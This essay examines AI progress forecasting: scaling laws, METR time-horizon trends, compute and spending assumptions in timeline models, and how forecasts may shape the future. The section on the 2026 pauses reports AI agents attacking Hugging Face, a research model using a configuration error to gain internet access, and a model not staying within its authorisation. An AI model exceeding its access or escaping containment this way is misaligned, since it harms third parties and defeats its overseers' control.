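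Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to use additional compute. They advised using most of it to enlarge the model, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times the size on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this approach. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

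Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute increases tenfold. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, although it was a quarter of the size.

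Researchers have given several reasons for the discrepancy. Kaplan's team used the same learning rate schedule for runs of every length. The learning rate controls how much each step changes the model. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the loss partway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a shorter run with its own schedule. Most of the earlier models were also small. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the discrepancy by including or leaving out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers.

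Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a different formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor on the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan's formula had no floor, although his team wrote that the trends must eventually level off for this reason. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its real size. They also think Hoffmann's formula often fits worse than other methods. The 0.05 in Kaplan's formula therefore depends on the particular experiments and the method used to fit them.

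Developers no longer follow either recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the lowest loss on a fixed training budget and did not count the cost of running the model afterwards. Some developers train smaller models on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run, which matters when many people will use them. Companies also use more compute after training by letting a model work longer on each answer, and Kaplan's formula does not cover this.

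### What a law of nature requires

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a law of nature, but they commonly look at how widely it holds, whether it explains anything, and whether it supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in different conditions. In the textbook example, no solid sphere of gold or uranium-235 is a mile wide. This is an accident in the case of gold, since someone with enough of it could make such a sphere, but it follows from a law in the case of uranium-235, because that much of it would explode.

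The philosopher James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a generalisation can explain events without holding everywhere, as long as it continues to hold when people change the conditions within some range. Hooke's law, for instance, states that a spring's stretch is proportional to the force on it, but this is true only up to a certain force. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares scaling laws with Hooke's law, Boyle's law of gases and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which are all simple patterns that scientists found by measurement.

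Scaling laws hold over a wide range of conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review backed by about 30 governments, found that they had held while training compute grew by a factor of between a million and a billion. They also hold under many changes to the model. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of up to 40, the loss changed by only a few per cent. But the fitted constants depend on the text and on how developers divide it into tokens, so they are not universal in the way the speed of light is.

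Nobody knows how far the scaling laws hold. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formulas would contradict one another at 10^24 operations of training compute, give or take a factor of ten, and must fail by then. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, but developers had already abandoned Kaplan's recipe, so those runs did not cleanly test the prediction.

Scaling laws have a mixed record on counterfactuals. Kaplan's recipe implied that a developer with Gopher's compute budget would have done worse by training a much smaller model on more text, and Chinchilla showed that this was false. Hoffmann's recipe correctly implied the opposite before anyone had trained a model of that size in that way. Both teams had fitted smooth curves over many orders of magnitude, so showing which counterfactuals to trust took an experiment that changed the recipe, as well as a good fit.

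### Where the power laws come from

If theorists could derive the curves from something more basic, they would have better reason to extend them and might learn where the curves stop. The most specific attempt is *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the fact that words in a text influence each other even when far apart, though less as the distance grows. In a small sample of text, chance coincidences hide the weaker influences. With more text, a model can detect them and so use more of the preceding words to predict the next one.

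Cagnetta and colleagues measured how fast the link between two tokens weakens with distance (β) and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls with more preceding text (γ). Noise in a sample of D tokens falls as D^(−1/2), so the distance over which these links are usable grows as D^(1/2β). The loss above its minimum then falls as D^(−γ/2β).

For a collection of simple children's stories, the team measured γ at 0.325 and β at 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of about 0.185. Ten times as much training text should let a model use context about 3.7 times as long and cut its loss above the floor by about 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the losses of models the team trained, and the team had not adjusted the theory to fit them.

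This kind of explanation makes a curve more like a law. It also makes the exponent a property of the text, so developers can change the exponent by choosing different text. But Cagnetta and colleagues used small models with a usable context of a few tens of tokens, while commercial models handle contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The theory covers only cases where text is the limit, not model size or compute.

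Brill (2024) offers another theory in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, which treats a dataset as clusters of examples, with one skill enough for a model to handle each cluster. If examples join up at random, then at a critical density the cluster sizes follow a power law, with a few very large clusters and many small ones. In this theory, models learn the largest clusters first, so each increase in model size adds smaller clusters and helps less. Brill tested this only on artificial data.

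Barkeshli and colleagues found that a scaling law can arise without power laws in the data. They trained small models to predict random walks, in which a path moves at random from point to point across a network. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, yet the loss still followed one, which fit much better than an exponential curve. Power laws in the data could still set the exponent for human language. Theorists now have several partial explanations of scaling laws, but none has predicted the exponent of a leading commercial model.

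On this evidence, a scaling law resembles Hooke's law for a spring that nobody has yet stretched to breaking point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", but says their consistency suggests that they reflect fundamental properties of how neural networks learn. The 2025 edition noted that, despite news reports of a breakdown, nobody had scientifically established one.

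### What a falling loss leaves out

Even if scaling laws predicted a model's loss exactly, they would not predict how useful it would be. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, and that researchers still had to check whether lower loss meant better performance on real tasks. The 2026 report adds that returns to users and investors may not rise smoothly with compute. Its example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved as the scaling laws predicted. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and did better on many tests.

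In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio (2024) extend the argument from tasks to people. They point out that any measure of performance reflects the people whose data the testers used. As a dataset grows, it includes more communities, and these may want incompatible things from a model. A fairness test designed in the United States, for instance, may compare racial groups and overlook caste, which matters in India. A score can therefore improve while the model gets worse by the standards of some of the people it affects.

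Diaz and Madaio have weaker evidence that models serve some communities worse as they grow. They cite research in which adding languages to multilingual models worsened performance in every language. But this happens when many languages share a fixed number of parameters, and scaling usually adds parameters. They also describe the gains from more data as superlinear, while Kaplan and colleagues reported diminishing returns. They give no case in which a larger model served a community worse by that community's own measure.

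Their objection applies to anyone who promises that AI will get better for everybody on the grounds that loss on a fixed set of text falls with compute. It does not affect the claim about loss itself. A forecaster who predicts that AI will replace a particular job makes a similar inference and needs separate evidence about that job.

### Moore's law as a shared target

AI executives often defend scaling laws by comparing them with Moore's law. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told the company's Ignite conference on 19 November 2024 that "these are not physical laws" but observations that hold true, as Moore's law did for a long time (Channel Futures, *Nadella’s Ignite 2024 Keynote Sticks to Now-Familiar Hyperscaler Script*, 2024). He had already called scaling laws an empirical observation in Berlin on 24 October (Nadella, 2024), so the remark was not a concession in the debate at the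 time over whether scaling had hit a wall.

At Ignite, Nadella also described scaling laws as a doubling of performance every six months, but Kaplan's formula contains no rate over time. Suppose a company increases its training compute fivefold each year, the recent pace for the largest models according to the 2026 report. With an exponent of 0.05, its models' loss falls by about 8% a year. If the company stops increasing compute, the loss stops falling, but the formula remains as accurate as before.

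Gordon Moore's original claim did have dates. In 1965, when he ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, he noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled about every year. He projected that it would rise from about 60 to 65,000 by 1975, which is ten doublings. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. The popular figure of 18 months, which Nadella used, comes from an Intel colleague's estimate of how quickly chip performance would double, which also counted faster transistors.

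Moore's law held so regularly partly because the industry planned for it. Nothing about silicon itself requires a two-year interval. A chip factory depends on many suppliers, who have to invest years ahead, and a new machine for printing circuits is useless without materials that work with it. In the 1990s the American industry association began publishing roadmaps, which became international at the end of the decade. They set out the circuit sizes, materials and equipment the industry would need in each future year, and marked in red the needs that nobody yet knew how to meet. Moore pointed to the association's roadmap when he made his remark about a self-fulfilling prophecy.

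Software companies planned around the same curve. Nadella (2025) recalled that Bill Gates showed staff Moore's law and the trend in computer memory each year and told them to "go fill it with software". Programs written for future computers gave customers a reason to buy those computers, and the sales helped pay for new factories.

The chip industry's planning worked because the improvements it planned were physically achievable. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrank a transistor and lowered its voltage in proportion, the power used by each square millimetre stayed the same. Making every dimension 30% smaller roughly halved a transistor's area, so a chip could hold twice as many without running hotter. This stopped working around 2005, because engineers could not lower the voltage much further without too much current leaking. Clock speeds stalled, and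 manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead.

Transistor counts kept rising, but more slowly and at greater cost. Intel's chief executive said in 2015 that doubling took closer to two and a half years, and the international roadmap published its last edition in 2016. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase that the steady curve did not show.

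Coordination therefore set much of the timing, but it could not solve physical problems. Chip makers planned for years to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and most expected to do so in the 2000s. The light source was so hard to build that the first mass-produced chips made this way did not arrive until around 2019.

By contrast, the 2026 report uses passenger aircraft as its example of progress that stalls. Their speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Faster flight was possible, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few airlines wanted to pay for it. A forecaster who extended the curve in 1960 would have overestimated how fast most airliners would fly, even though engineers could build faster ones.

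A scaling law for AI is more like Dennard's result than like Moore's law. Dennard gave engineers a reason to expect a benefit from shrinking transistors, and Kaplan's formula gives developers a reason to expect lower loss from more compute, but neither predicts when the improvement will happen. AI has no published roadmap like the chip industry's, but companies can watch one another's spending and release dates, which may partly serve the same purpose.

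### What METR's trend names

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. The best-known finding is that this length doubles about every seven months (METR's fitted value was about 207 days, from models released since 2019). Using a seven-month doubling time, the 2026 report projects that AI will complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030.

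METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, but for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months.

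METR fitted the 196-day and 89-day doubling times to the same set of measurements and changed only the starting date, so these figures do not show one quantity speeding up and then slowing down. The choice of starting date matters a great deal for a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table. A working month of 167 hours is about 31 times as long, or about five doublings.

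| Doubling time | Models behind the fit | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | July 2028 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | September 2027 |
| 4 months | later readings | July 2027 |
| 89 days | since 2024 | February 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are 17 months apart. Measurement errors can matter less than the choice of starting date. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the doubling time stayed the same, a 20% reduction would delay the dates in the table by only one to two months.

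A forecaster can defend either end of the range. The longer series includes more models, so a few unusual ones affect it less. The shorter series leaves out models built with methods that developers have since changed. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and companies have since put much more effort into training models to work through long problems. If that change caused the acceleration, the older data come from a process that has ended. But two years of faster growth could also be a one-time gain from the new method, which will fade once companies have used it up.

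More data will not settle this soon, because models are reaching the limit of what current tests can measure. METR found in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. According to the 2026 report, the tasks also leave out difficulties of real work, such as incomplete information and coordination with other people, so the curve may overstate progress.

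The trend also does poorly on the counterfactual test. Suppose every AI company had frozen its compute in 2024. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas predict that larger training runs would then have contributed no further reductions in loss. METR's curve can't be used to make a similar prediction, because it combines the effects of compute, new methods, training aimed at programming and the money that paid for them all. It summarizes well what companies achieved while they were increasing all of these, and anyone who extends it to 2028 is assuming that they will continue to do so.

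## Are computing power, investment and policy given or chosen?

Unlike METR's curve, most timeline models include separate assumptions about how fast spending will grow and how fast chips and algorithms will improve, so a reader can see where the decisions of companies and governments enter the model.

Economists call an input exogenous if the modeller sets it outside the model, and endogenous if the model calculates it. A farmer forecasting the harvest may treat rainfall as exogenous. Irrigation is also exogenous if the farmer enters a fixed amount of water, but it becomes endogenous if the forecast includes a rule for turning on the sprinklers when the soil dries.

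Exogenous inputs, which the modeller leaves unexplained, include many things that people choose, such as budgets. An endogenous input can leave little room for choice, like the sprinklers in the example, which always come on.

### How spending enters the models

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. In her central case, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest national economy. The price of computing halves about every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit. Spending in the model would not change if AI suddenly earned a great deal of money. The only political assumption is the 1% ceiling, a guess about how much a society would let anyone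 spend on one project.

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made more of the inputs respond to events in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, hardware and algorithms improve as research accumulates, and AI speeds up this progress when it takes over research tasks. Davidson set the growth rates for spending in advance, with a higher rate once AI can automate a certain share of tasks, because he expected investors to recognise AI's value at that point. Investors in the model therefore respond to capability only by increasing their spending faster, never by withdrawing.

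In a separate compute forecast published by the *AI 2027* team, Romeo Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25 times a year and to reach about ten times its March 2025 level by December 2027. The rate combines better chips (1.35 times a year) with more of them (1.65 times a year). The forecast has no separate rule for spending, and it treats export controls as affecting how much computing power China gets but not how fast the total grows.

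The group's later model multiplies training compute by software efficiency. Efficiency is endogenous, since it depends on human researchers, AI assistance and the compute available for experiments. Compute and staff numbers are exogenous, meaning they are set outside the model, and the AI Futures Project told a reader that growth in both slows over the projection. The endogenous part accounts for much of the three-to-five-year delay in the forecast that the group announced in December 2025, when it lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

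*GATE* (2025), a model hosted by the research group Epoch AI, goes furthest in calculating investment within the model instead of taking it as given. One part turns investment into effective compute, another uses that compute to automate tasks, and a third calculates how automation affects output, consumption and further investment. A single imaginary decision-maker, representing the whole economy, divides each year's output between consumption now and investment that will allow more consumption later. If automation is expected to bring high returns, investment rises.

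| Model | Rule | Spending | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI arrives when spending × computing per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ requirement | Doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy | Only through the ceiling |
| Davidson | Efficiency ∝ (cumulative research)^r | Fixed growth rate, which rises once AI can automate enough tasks | None, unless the user changes a setting |
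| AI 2027 compute forecast | Compute after *t* years = today's compute × 2.25^*t* | Implied by chip production | Export controls affect China's share |
| AI Futures Project | Effective compute = training compute × software efficiency | Series entered from outside | Forecast applies only if nothing but technology limits the pace |
| *GATE* | Choose investment to maximise Σ β^*t* · u(output − investment) | Responds to expected returns | None, unless the user changes a setting |

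In the *GATE* rule, u is the benefit people get from consumption, and β, a number slightly below 1, makes later benefits count for less.

*GATE* models investment as a decision, but it shows little human choice because its decision-maker always does what maximises consumption. The model has no voters, regulators or rival states, and its decision-maker never refuses a profitable investment out of fear. Three of its developers, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, are the founders of Mechanize, and the model closely reflects their determinism. When it optimises freely, its optimal plan is to spend trillions of dollars at once, many times what companies were spending when it was released. Either companies are badly underinvesting, or real investors face doubts and limits that the model omits.

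Cotra's fixed trend is cruder, but a reader can replace it with a lower one and see how the result changes. An exogenous input is therefore more useful than an endogenous one for asking what a government could change, but only if someone tries other values, and few readers do.

### What "technically feasible" means

Until August 2026, readers could not tell what political assumptions lay behind the AI Futures Project's dates. The group's supplementary documents implied that the authors had adjusted for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but the authors had not thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. On 16 August, the group corrected the documents and stated that its forecasts describe what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It considered this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

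The change makes the forecasters' disagreements easier to interpret. Lifland and colleagues report median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 from Kokotajlo, January 2029 from Brendan Halstead and January 2030 from Lifland. Since all three now answer the same question, the differences reflect their views of the technology, whereas before they also reflected their views of Congress.

The forecast leaves out how likely the condition is to hold, so a reader who thinks a slowdown is possible has to lower the group's probabilities.

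The phrase also overstates what the model represents. It would probably be technically feasible for a government that treated AI as a wartime programme to build data centres faster than companies do, but the model's compute series follow what the authors expect companies to buy. Halstead noted that nobody had updated the series since December, and that he had since become more optimistic about AI companies' capital spending. If the series described a physical limit, a change in expected budgets would not matter. The condition therefore means roughly that companies invest as expected and nobody stops them. The wording the group adopted in November, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is closer to this, although the forecast would still apply if a stock-market crash halved investment, because the slowdown would not be deliberate.

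In August the group also began using revenue as one of three ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be, not to work out how much compute companies can afford. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The group found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. It then extended that trend to the revenue it guessed a company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder.

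This method forecasts revenue from capability. A slowdown in data-centre construction would reduce forecast revenue by slowing capability growth, but higher revenue would not increase chip purchases in the forecast. The authors also concede that the method omits other causes of revenue growth, such as profit margins and the share of compute that companies devote to serving customers.

Kokotajlo was encouraged that three methods, based on task length, coding uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date. But in the full model all three use the same compute series, so their agreement is no evidence that companies will keep spending as expected. The group's simplest calculation has no spending term. Kokotajlo put current coding uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which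 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The five-month doubling time depends on investment, but the calculation cannot be used to estimate how much it would lengthen if investors lost interest.

### A toy arrival date

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a spending assumption can matter. Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Each year, spending grows by a factor of 2.5, hardware computing power per dollar by 1.3, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 9.75 a year (2.5 × 1.3 × 3), and the capability arrives in about 3.0 years (ln 1,000 / ln 9.75).

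If spending grows for one year and then stays flat, developers end that year with 9.75 times today's effective compute and still need to multiply it by about 103. Improvements in hardware and algorithms together multiply effective compute by 3.9 each year, so the rest takes another 3.4 years and the capability arrives after about 4.4 years.

The delay depends heavily on how far away the threshold is:

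| Effective compute needed, relative to today | Spending keeps growing | Spending flat after year one | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 years | 1.0 years | about 3 days |
| 1,000 times | 3.0 years | 4.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 6.1 years | 9.5 years | 3.4 years |

A mistake about how much compute a capability needs can matter as much as a mistake about spending. If the capability needed 10,000 times today's compute instead of 1,000, it would arrive a year later even with spending growing as before. Forecasters therefore cannot settle a date by debating investment while estimates of the required compute differ by factors of ten or more.

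The example also treats algorithms as independent of spending, which is doubtful. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments need compute.

### Estimates of a compute slowdown

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modelled how AI progress depends on compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. According to *METR Time Horizons*, they found that compute and METR's time horizon had both grown by three to four times a year. In their model, compute improves AI directly and is also used for the experiments that improve algorithms. Each algorithmic improvement is harder to find than the last, so steady algorithmic progress needs steadily growing compute. They concluded that the logarithm of the time horizon grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so if compute growth halves, the growth of the horizon halves too.

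They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its compute, in which growth slows. Under these projections, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks about seven years later than if the past trend continued. The delay is far longer than in the toy example, where algorithms kept improving at full speed.

Changing the toy example to follow their reasoning shows how much this assumption matters. With spending flat, physical compute grows only 1.3 times a year instead of 3.25 times (2.5 × 1.3), which is about 22% of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, it falls from 3 times a year to about 1.28 times. Together they give about 1.66 times a year, and the capability arrives after about 10 years instead of 4.4. This overstates how quickly algorithmic progress would slow, since ideas from earlier experiments would keep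 producing gains for a while.

*METR Time Horizons* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from recent history. It argues that companies gained about two extra years of progress in 2024 and 2025 from reinforcement learning, a new kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, without compute costs rising faster than before. If companies can make similar discoveries again, capability depends less on compute than the proportional rule implies. But the post's best guess was still a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

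The evidence from late 2026 also counts against strict proportionality. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Whitfill and his colleagues had ruled out AI speeding up research enough to sustain progress, but METR thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration. A freeze on new chips might still slow AI research a great deal, because AI systems that do research run on chips, and METR's statement about training compute does not show how much compute Anthropic used for experiments.

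The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a much stronger intervention. In the project's summary, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Because the scenario is a recommendation, the ten-year delay is closer to a target than to an estimate of what governments would achieve.

### The pauses of 2026

Two days after the AI Futures Project made its dates conditional on the fastest feasible progress, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving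 our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause also covered the company's internal use of its most advanced models.

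In late September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). By 19 November, however, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi discussed in *AI #195* along with new models from Anthropic and Google.

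The companies made these decisions themselves, within days or weeks, while several of their leaders were calling for slower development. No timeline model includes the possibility that a developer stops because its system escaped. A forecaster who treated policy as fixed background would have been wrong about OpenAI's October release, though not necessarily about the longer trend.

### Whether the trend moved

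The pauses did not visibly slow the trend. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, one of them in September or October, after its own pause. Progress at Anthropic had accelerated even though its chief executive, while METR was still at work, had called for the industry to slow down, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out.

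But the measurements could hardly have detected such short pauses. In August the AI Futures Project put progress on the ECI at 15 points a year, so stopping all progress for 11 days would reduce the gain by less than half a point. That is too small to stand out when estimates of progress vary so much. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the data. Including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

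OpenAI's pauses would also be hard to see in data from Anthropic. Whichever company is ahead sets the frontier, so if one company stops, the frontier keeps moving as long as a close rival continues. To measure how much the pauses slowed OpenAI, an analyst would need data on its own progress before and after them.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time with the predictions of AI 2027 and extensions of METR's curve. From June to October 2026, the length grew far more slowly than either implied. Those months include the pauses, but Naam attributes the slow growth to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks with clear right answers leave out. He also thinks the gap between the forecasts and the real data is widening. His comparison cannot distinguish the effect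 of a pause from that of an inflated forecast, because both would make progress look slow.

The measured trend also depends on whether it includes internal models or only public ones. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace, but that this account fails once unreleased models are included. A company that shelves a release therefore lowers the public curve without necessarily slowing its internal progress. Stopping training does slow that progress, but the public may not see the effect for months.

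Outsiders have limited means of checking any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision, saying the details would give rivals a roadmap. If he is right, companies' choices about whether to publish their methods affect how fast algorithms improve elsewhere, but timeline models include those choices only as part of a trend.

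### The modellers' reply

Modellers can answer that every forecast takes something as given, and that it is reasonable to do this with computing power over a year or two. Data centres take a long time to build, and companies order chips well in advance, so much of the computing power available in 2027 depended on decisions made by 2026. The toy example supports this argument, because freezing spending after a year delays reaching the threshold by three days when the threshold is only ten times today's effective compute.

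They can also argue that limits on supply are less serious than critics suppose. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes how researchers, in work commissioned by Google DeepMind, extended the trends in compute, power and training data to 2030, looked for bottlenecks, and judged that each could probably be overcome. The result shows that companies could continue these trends if they kept paying, but not that they will.

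Forecasters can hold policy fixed without thinking it should stay that way. In the same post as their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

The defence is weaker for more distant forecasts, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts extend decades ahead. In August, Halstead gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after January 2050, and Lifland gave a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070. Nobody has a sound basis for assuming particular budgets for AI companies that far ahead. Lifland's median of January 2030 depends much less on such guesses than his later dates do. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the assumptions of influential compute models by varying their inputs, as climate and economic modellers do. These tests would be most useful for the later dates.

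Even over a few months, when their stock of chips is fixed, companies can choose how much training to do. OpenAI stopped training during the September pause although it kept its data centres. A company can also move chips from training to serving customers, and on 18 November the AI Futures Project published a proposal to slow AI development by reallocating compute. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved during the initial stage of training, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the measure to pace development. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, the quantity that scaling laws predict, so companies that accepted the proposal would be limiting how fast they moved along the same curve that forecasters extend.

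## Can a forecast that changes the future still be accurate?

Timeline models that take spending and policy as given leave out the forecast's own possible influence on both. If investors or governments act on a published date, the forecaster has to predict a future that includes their reaction. Such a forecast may still be accurate, even if it has had a large effect.

### Four kinds of performativity

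*Performing Theory?*, the opening chapter of Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera*, classifies the ways economics can affect an economy. Generic performativity means only that people such as traders or regulators use a theory, model or set of data. Effective performativity means that this use makes a difference to what happens. Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that using a model makes the economy more like the model, while counterperformativity means that using it makes the economy less like the model.

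The same terms apply to AI forecasts. Suppose a minister quotes a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030. Her use of it is generic performativity, and only that if she would have signed the same budget anyway. If the forecast persuades her to pay for a data centre, it is effective. If AGI would otherwise have arrived after 2030 and the data centre makes it arrive sooner, the forecast is Barnesian. If the forecast instead alarms her into passing a law that delays AGI well beyond 2030, it is counterperformative.

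Observers can easily see that people use a model, but it is harder to tell whether the model makes a difference. MacKenzie mentions two scholars who in effect suggested that game theory had little effect on the outcomes of American radio-frequency auctions, despite its celebrated role in them.

### Option prices before and after the formula

MacKenzie's main case concerns options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price up to a certain date. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for their value in 1973, and Robert C. Merton, whose father wrote *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave it a more rigorous basis. They argued that a trader who owns an option can cancel its risk by betting against the right number of shares and constantly adjusting that number. The option's price must then be the one at which this combination earns the same return as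 a safe loan, because any other price would let somebody make a guaranteed profit.

The formula did not describe the market well at first. In *An Equation and Its Worlds*, MacKenzie (2003) reports that Black and Scholes compared it with a New York broker's records and found only an approximate fit. An organised options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, and Scholes's student Dan Galai found that its early prices departed from the formula even more than New York's had. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences in Chicago were too small to matter economically.

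Traders helped to close the gap by buying options that were cheap compared with the formula and selling options on the same share that were expensive, which they identified using Black's price sheets. This trading particularly helped the formula pass its most important test, which was whether all options on one share that expire on the same day had the same implied volatility. Implied volatility is the amount of movement in the share price that would make the formula give the option's market price. It should be the same for these options because they concern the same share over the same period.

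The formula also helped make its own assumptions more realistic. Black and Scholes had assumed that traders could borrow freely, but an American rule, Regulation T, prevented investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Regulators relaxed the rule for professional options dealers as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the number given by the formula. The exchange's lawyer recalled that the formula had removed the suspicion that options were a form of gambling.

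MacKenzie does not treat the change in prices as proof, since prices could have moved for other reasons. Mixon (2009) compared older and modern option markets and concluded that the new models had not fundamentally changed how people priced options, although market prices had come much closer to the models' prices. The biggest change was a sharp fall in implied volatility relative to the actual movement of share prices. This fall came as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, before the price sheets would have had time to spread, which suggests that the exchange itself mattered.

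The close fit did not last. Rubinstein wrote in *Implied Binomial Trees* that the formula had become increasingly unreliable in the markets where one would expect it to be most accurate. For options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, implied volatility was about the same at every exercise price from 1986 until the stock market crash of October 1987. After the crash, it was higher at low exercise prices than at high ones, which economists often attribute to fear of another crash.

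Option theory may have contributed to the crash through portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from the theory that many funds had adopted. The strategy required funds to sell as prices fell, and their selling may have pushed prices down further. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use that term only for cases like this, where using a model creates conditions that contradict it, and not for models that merely fail to fit the market.

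*Mispricing of S&P 500 Index Options* finds that option prices before the crash fitted the formula reasonably well but were still wrong when judged against the index's actual record of returns. Traders set option prices, so they could bring them into line with the formula, but they could not make the index behave as the formula assumed. Similarly, forecasts of early AGI could bring budgets and share prices into line with an early date without making AGI arrive any sooner.

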